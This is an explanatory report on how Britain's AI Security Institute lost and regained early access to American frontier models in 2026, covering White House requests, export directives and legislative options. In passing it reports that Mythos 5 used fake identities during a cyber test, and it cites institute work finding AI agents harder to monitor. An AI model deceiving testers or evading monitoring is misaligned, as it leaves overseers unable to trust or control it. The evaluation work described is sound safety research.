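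American work clearly influenced the document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it builds on existing guidance, "most notably" NIST's AI 800-2. It is harder to judge how much American staff contributed directly. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the questions left open in San Diego, but the British account mentions no American paper. The United States had also been absent from the network's joint tests, so it may have put less work into its membership than Britain did.

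In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She did not present this as a substitute for working with the United States.

The institutes could also cooperate by using the same software. The UK institute developed Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and released it as open source in 2024. Neither NIST's September 2025 notice nor the British account of the Seoul meeting mentions Inspect, so they do not show whether the US institute used it. The US institute could use Inspect without working with the UK institute, because anyone can download it for free.

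## Why did Britain lose early access to some American models in 2026, and how was it restored?

In September 2026 the UK institute did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a new Anthropic model. By then the White House was asking American developers to keep new models from British testers until US officials had examined them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, and the UK institute later tested another Anthropic model before its release. The dispute grew out of a change in US policy. The administration had revoked Executive Order 14110, but in spring 2026 it began reviewing powerful models itself, largely because of what one of them could do to computer networks.

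### The British tests of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. According to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the UK institute had early access. The institute had tested models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems.

AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

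The institute also tested models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which represented an industrial site.

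Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

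### Washington turns to reviewing models

The administration had spent a year removing rules on AI, but after Mythos it considered adding some. In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the risks from models like Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) also described a plan to have the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local government.

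Officials were also discussing a broader executive order that would require the government to review new models before release. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* named Mythos as the trigger and reported that the National Security Agency was already using the model. It also cited public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser.

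On 5 May the US institute announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) called this a policy shift. That was more true of the White House than of the institute, which had had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Officials said the new partnerships built on work done under Biden. The institute now had access to five companies' models instead of two, and the White House wanted to know what it found.

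### The export directive and the June order

Around mid-June, the administration went much further. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to block foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pulling both, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

The British government, still led by Keir Starmer, spent several days asking for an exemption, with little success. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of Britain getting special treatment. American officials indicated that if they relaxed the block, they would probably do so for every country. The restrictions were temporary, but they showed that Washington could cut Britain off from an American model at short notice and would not necessarily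 treat it differently from other foreign countries.

Trump also signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that month, which was milder than the plan officials had discussed in May. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and it ruled out making that process a licensing regime.

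In late June, before the process existed, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, although its executives said that no voluntary framework was in place yet. Anthropic had received its export directive only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that the government might force it to comply if it refused.

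By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in early August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so the public could not check whether it gave American testers priority over foreign ones.

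Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by then. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, warned that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute access beforehand. The model had looser safeguards than an ordinary release, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, could use it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Ross Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access but declined to submit the model to the British one.

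The White House's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

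The senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's second reason: "Because they're American companies." The official added that the administration had followed the same policy for each earlier frontier model.

The security reason makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government that sees it first has time to repair its own systems. But giving a few British government testers access would have added little to the risk of the model leaking. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, most of the danger remains even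 when the UK institute has no access.

The delay was also long for a security check. When Politico's story appeared, American organisations had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks. A short American review before launch would have done Britain little harm if its testers had then had their turn, but the model launched before they could test it.

### How long the dispute lasted

The UK institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least its launch, 40 days before the Telegraph reported the reversal. The request had been public for only the last 17 of those days, after Politico reported it.

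| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos 5.1 launched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 | 0 |
| 9 September | ITPro relays the report that the UK institute did not get it | 8 |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | 23 |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the request | 24 |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | 40 |

Even 40 days is approximate, because pre-release testing would have started some time before 1 September and the White House may have changed its mind before the Telegraph found out. The date of the original request is also unknown. Butcher wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the White House gave the instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That order of events is possible only if the request reached Anthropic by 1 September.

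It is also uncertain how many models Britain missed, and only the loss of Mythos 5.1 is reasonably certain. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took these to be the models covered by the request and counted Opus 5.5 as the second that Anthropic had declined to submit. Stan's account, published the same day, named only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. There is no comparable confirmation for Opus 5.5 or either OpenAI model, and OpenAI declined to comment.

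### Had this been the policy for every model?

The official's claim does not fit the UK institute's record under the same administration. In 2025 the institute's staff worked on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 before their release. In April 2026 they had early access to Mythos Preview, the model that had first alarmed Washington.

The UK institute's access to later models also suggests that there was no policy of withholding every new frontier model from Britain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first frontier model Anthropic had kept from the institute before launch, so the institute must have received its predecessors before they launched. On 9 September, other developers were still giving the institute models before release, which such a policy would have stopped.

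The official may have meant only that the US government always expected to test new models itself. That is more plausible, at least from May 2026, when the US institute had agreements with five developers. But the joint tests of late 2024 showed that American testing had not previously required Britain to wait. The White House began to control early access only in June, with GPT-5.6. Even if it applied the same rule to each of the most capable models after that, the policy was about three months old when the official described it.

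### Other explanations for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out the UK institute and declined to comment to Politico. The best clue is in its launch announcement, where Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more partners at home and abroad. If Anthropic had excluded British testers for its own reasons, it would not have needed to coordinate their access with Washington.

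There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that Anthropic was reacting to awkward findings the UK institute had published in July about Mythos 5, which had used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic had not linked its decision to the findings. They would have been a strange reason to stop, because the institute exists to find such behaviour and Anthropic had for years publicised the flaws that government testers found in its systems.

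The UK institute had also paused its riskiest cyber tests over the summer after an incident in its own testing, and it resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is a more serious alternative explanation, because a developer might reasonably hesitate to hand over a model with powerful hacking abilities until the institute had improved its security. But other companies kept supplying models during the pause, and neither the White House official nor Anthropic mentioned the incident. The incident may have made the decision easier, but the White House request remains the most likely cause.

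### The reversal and what followed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed course. Developers could again give the UK institute models before release without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

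The Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. That may be right, but the account flatters the British government, and the White House gave no explanation. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American position on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Americans may also simply have finished their review.

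The UK institute's later work is better evidence that access had resumed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, uses the institute's pre-deployment testing to argue that developers and other overseers were losing some of their ability to track what AI agents do. The models tested included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). So Anthropic, the company known to have held a model back, had supplied that model's successor before launch.

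The institute had also published a study of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before. It tested them on a much harder network than those it had used in April, with up-to-date protections and no planted route in. Both models took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

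The institute ran the OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, so it had more access than a customer, though it is unclear whether it had them before release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre immediately used the results to urge organisations to review their risk assessments. Early testing gives defenders more time to do this, and that extra time was much of what Britain stood to lose in September.

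### Is there a guarantee?

The administration stopped asking developers to withhold models but did not require them to share any. Reports of the reversal mention no written commitment, or anything else that would prevent the administration from asking developers to withhold the next model.

Neither the 2024 memorandum nor the Technology Prosperity Deal requires the US government to let developers show unreleased models to British officials. The UK institute therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the White House's, though the White House's consent hardly mattered before 2026.

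### Depending less on Washington

Britain had begun looking for other partners before the September dispute, as Kendall's remarks in April about "middle powers" showed. Such countries can share testing methods and staff, but they cannot replace access to American models, because a few companies in the United States and China develop most advanced AI. They may help Britain most in bargaining, because the US government would find it harder to refuse a group of allies with a large combined market than to refuse Britain alone, as it had been ready to do in June.

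Burnham took a similar approach on a larger scale when he promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so the two governments' positions on regulation were diverging just as they settled the dispute over testing.

The government also planned legislation. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also expected to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. In describing these plans, Butcher does not mention a duty on developers to submit models for testing.

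There is a good case for a British law requiring developers to submit their models. The UK institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 without any change in the law, any public notice or any breach of an agreement. Under such a law, a company could answer an informal American request by pointing out that it had no choice. The institute could also publish embarrassing results without worrying that it might lose access to the next model.

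But a legal duty would have been of limited help in September. Parliament could most easily impose testing as a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A British law also could not override a formal American export directive like the one in June. An American developer subject to both would probably obey the directive and delay its British launch.

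A law requiring access could also damage the cooperation that makes the institute's tests worthwhile. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered far more than a finished model. The law could require companies to hand over a model and documents, but making engineers volunteer what they suspect is wrong with their own system would be much harder. Companies that now treat British testers as free expert help might start sharing only the minimum their lawyers advised.

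This argument assumes that access depends on developers' goodwill, which was a fair assumption in 2025. But in September 2026, whatever goodwill Anthropic had towards the institute was not enough once the White House objected. A written American promise not to delay British testing would address that problem more directly than a duty on developers, with less risk to the institute's cooperation with them. Washington could still break the promise, but it would have to do so openly.
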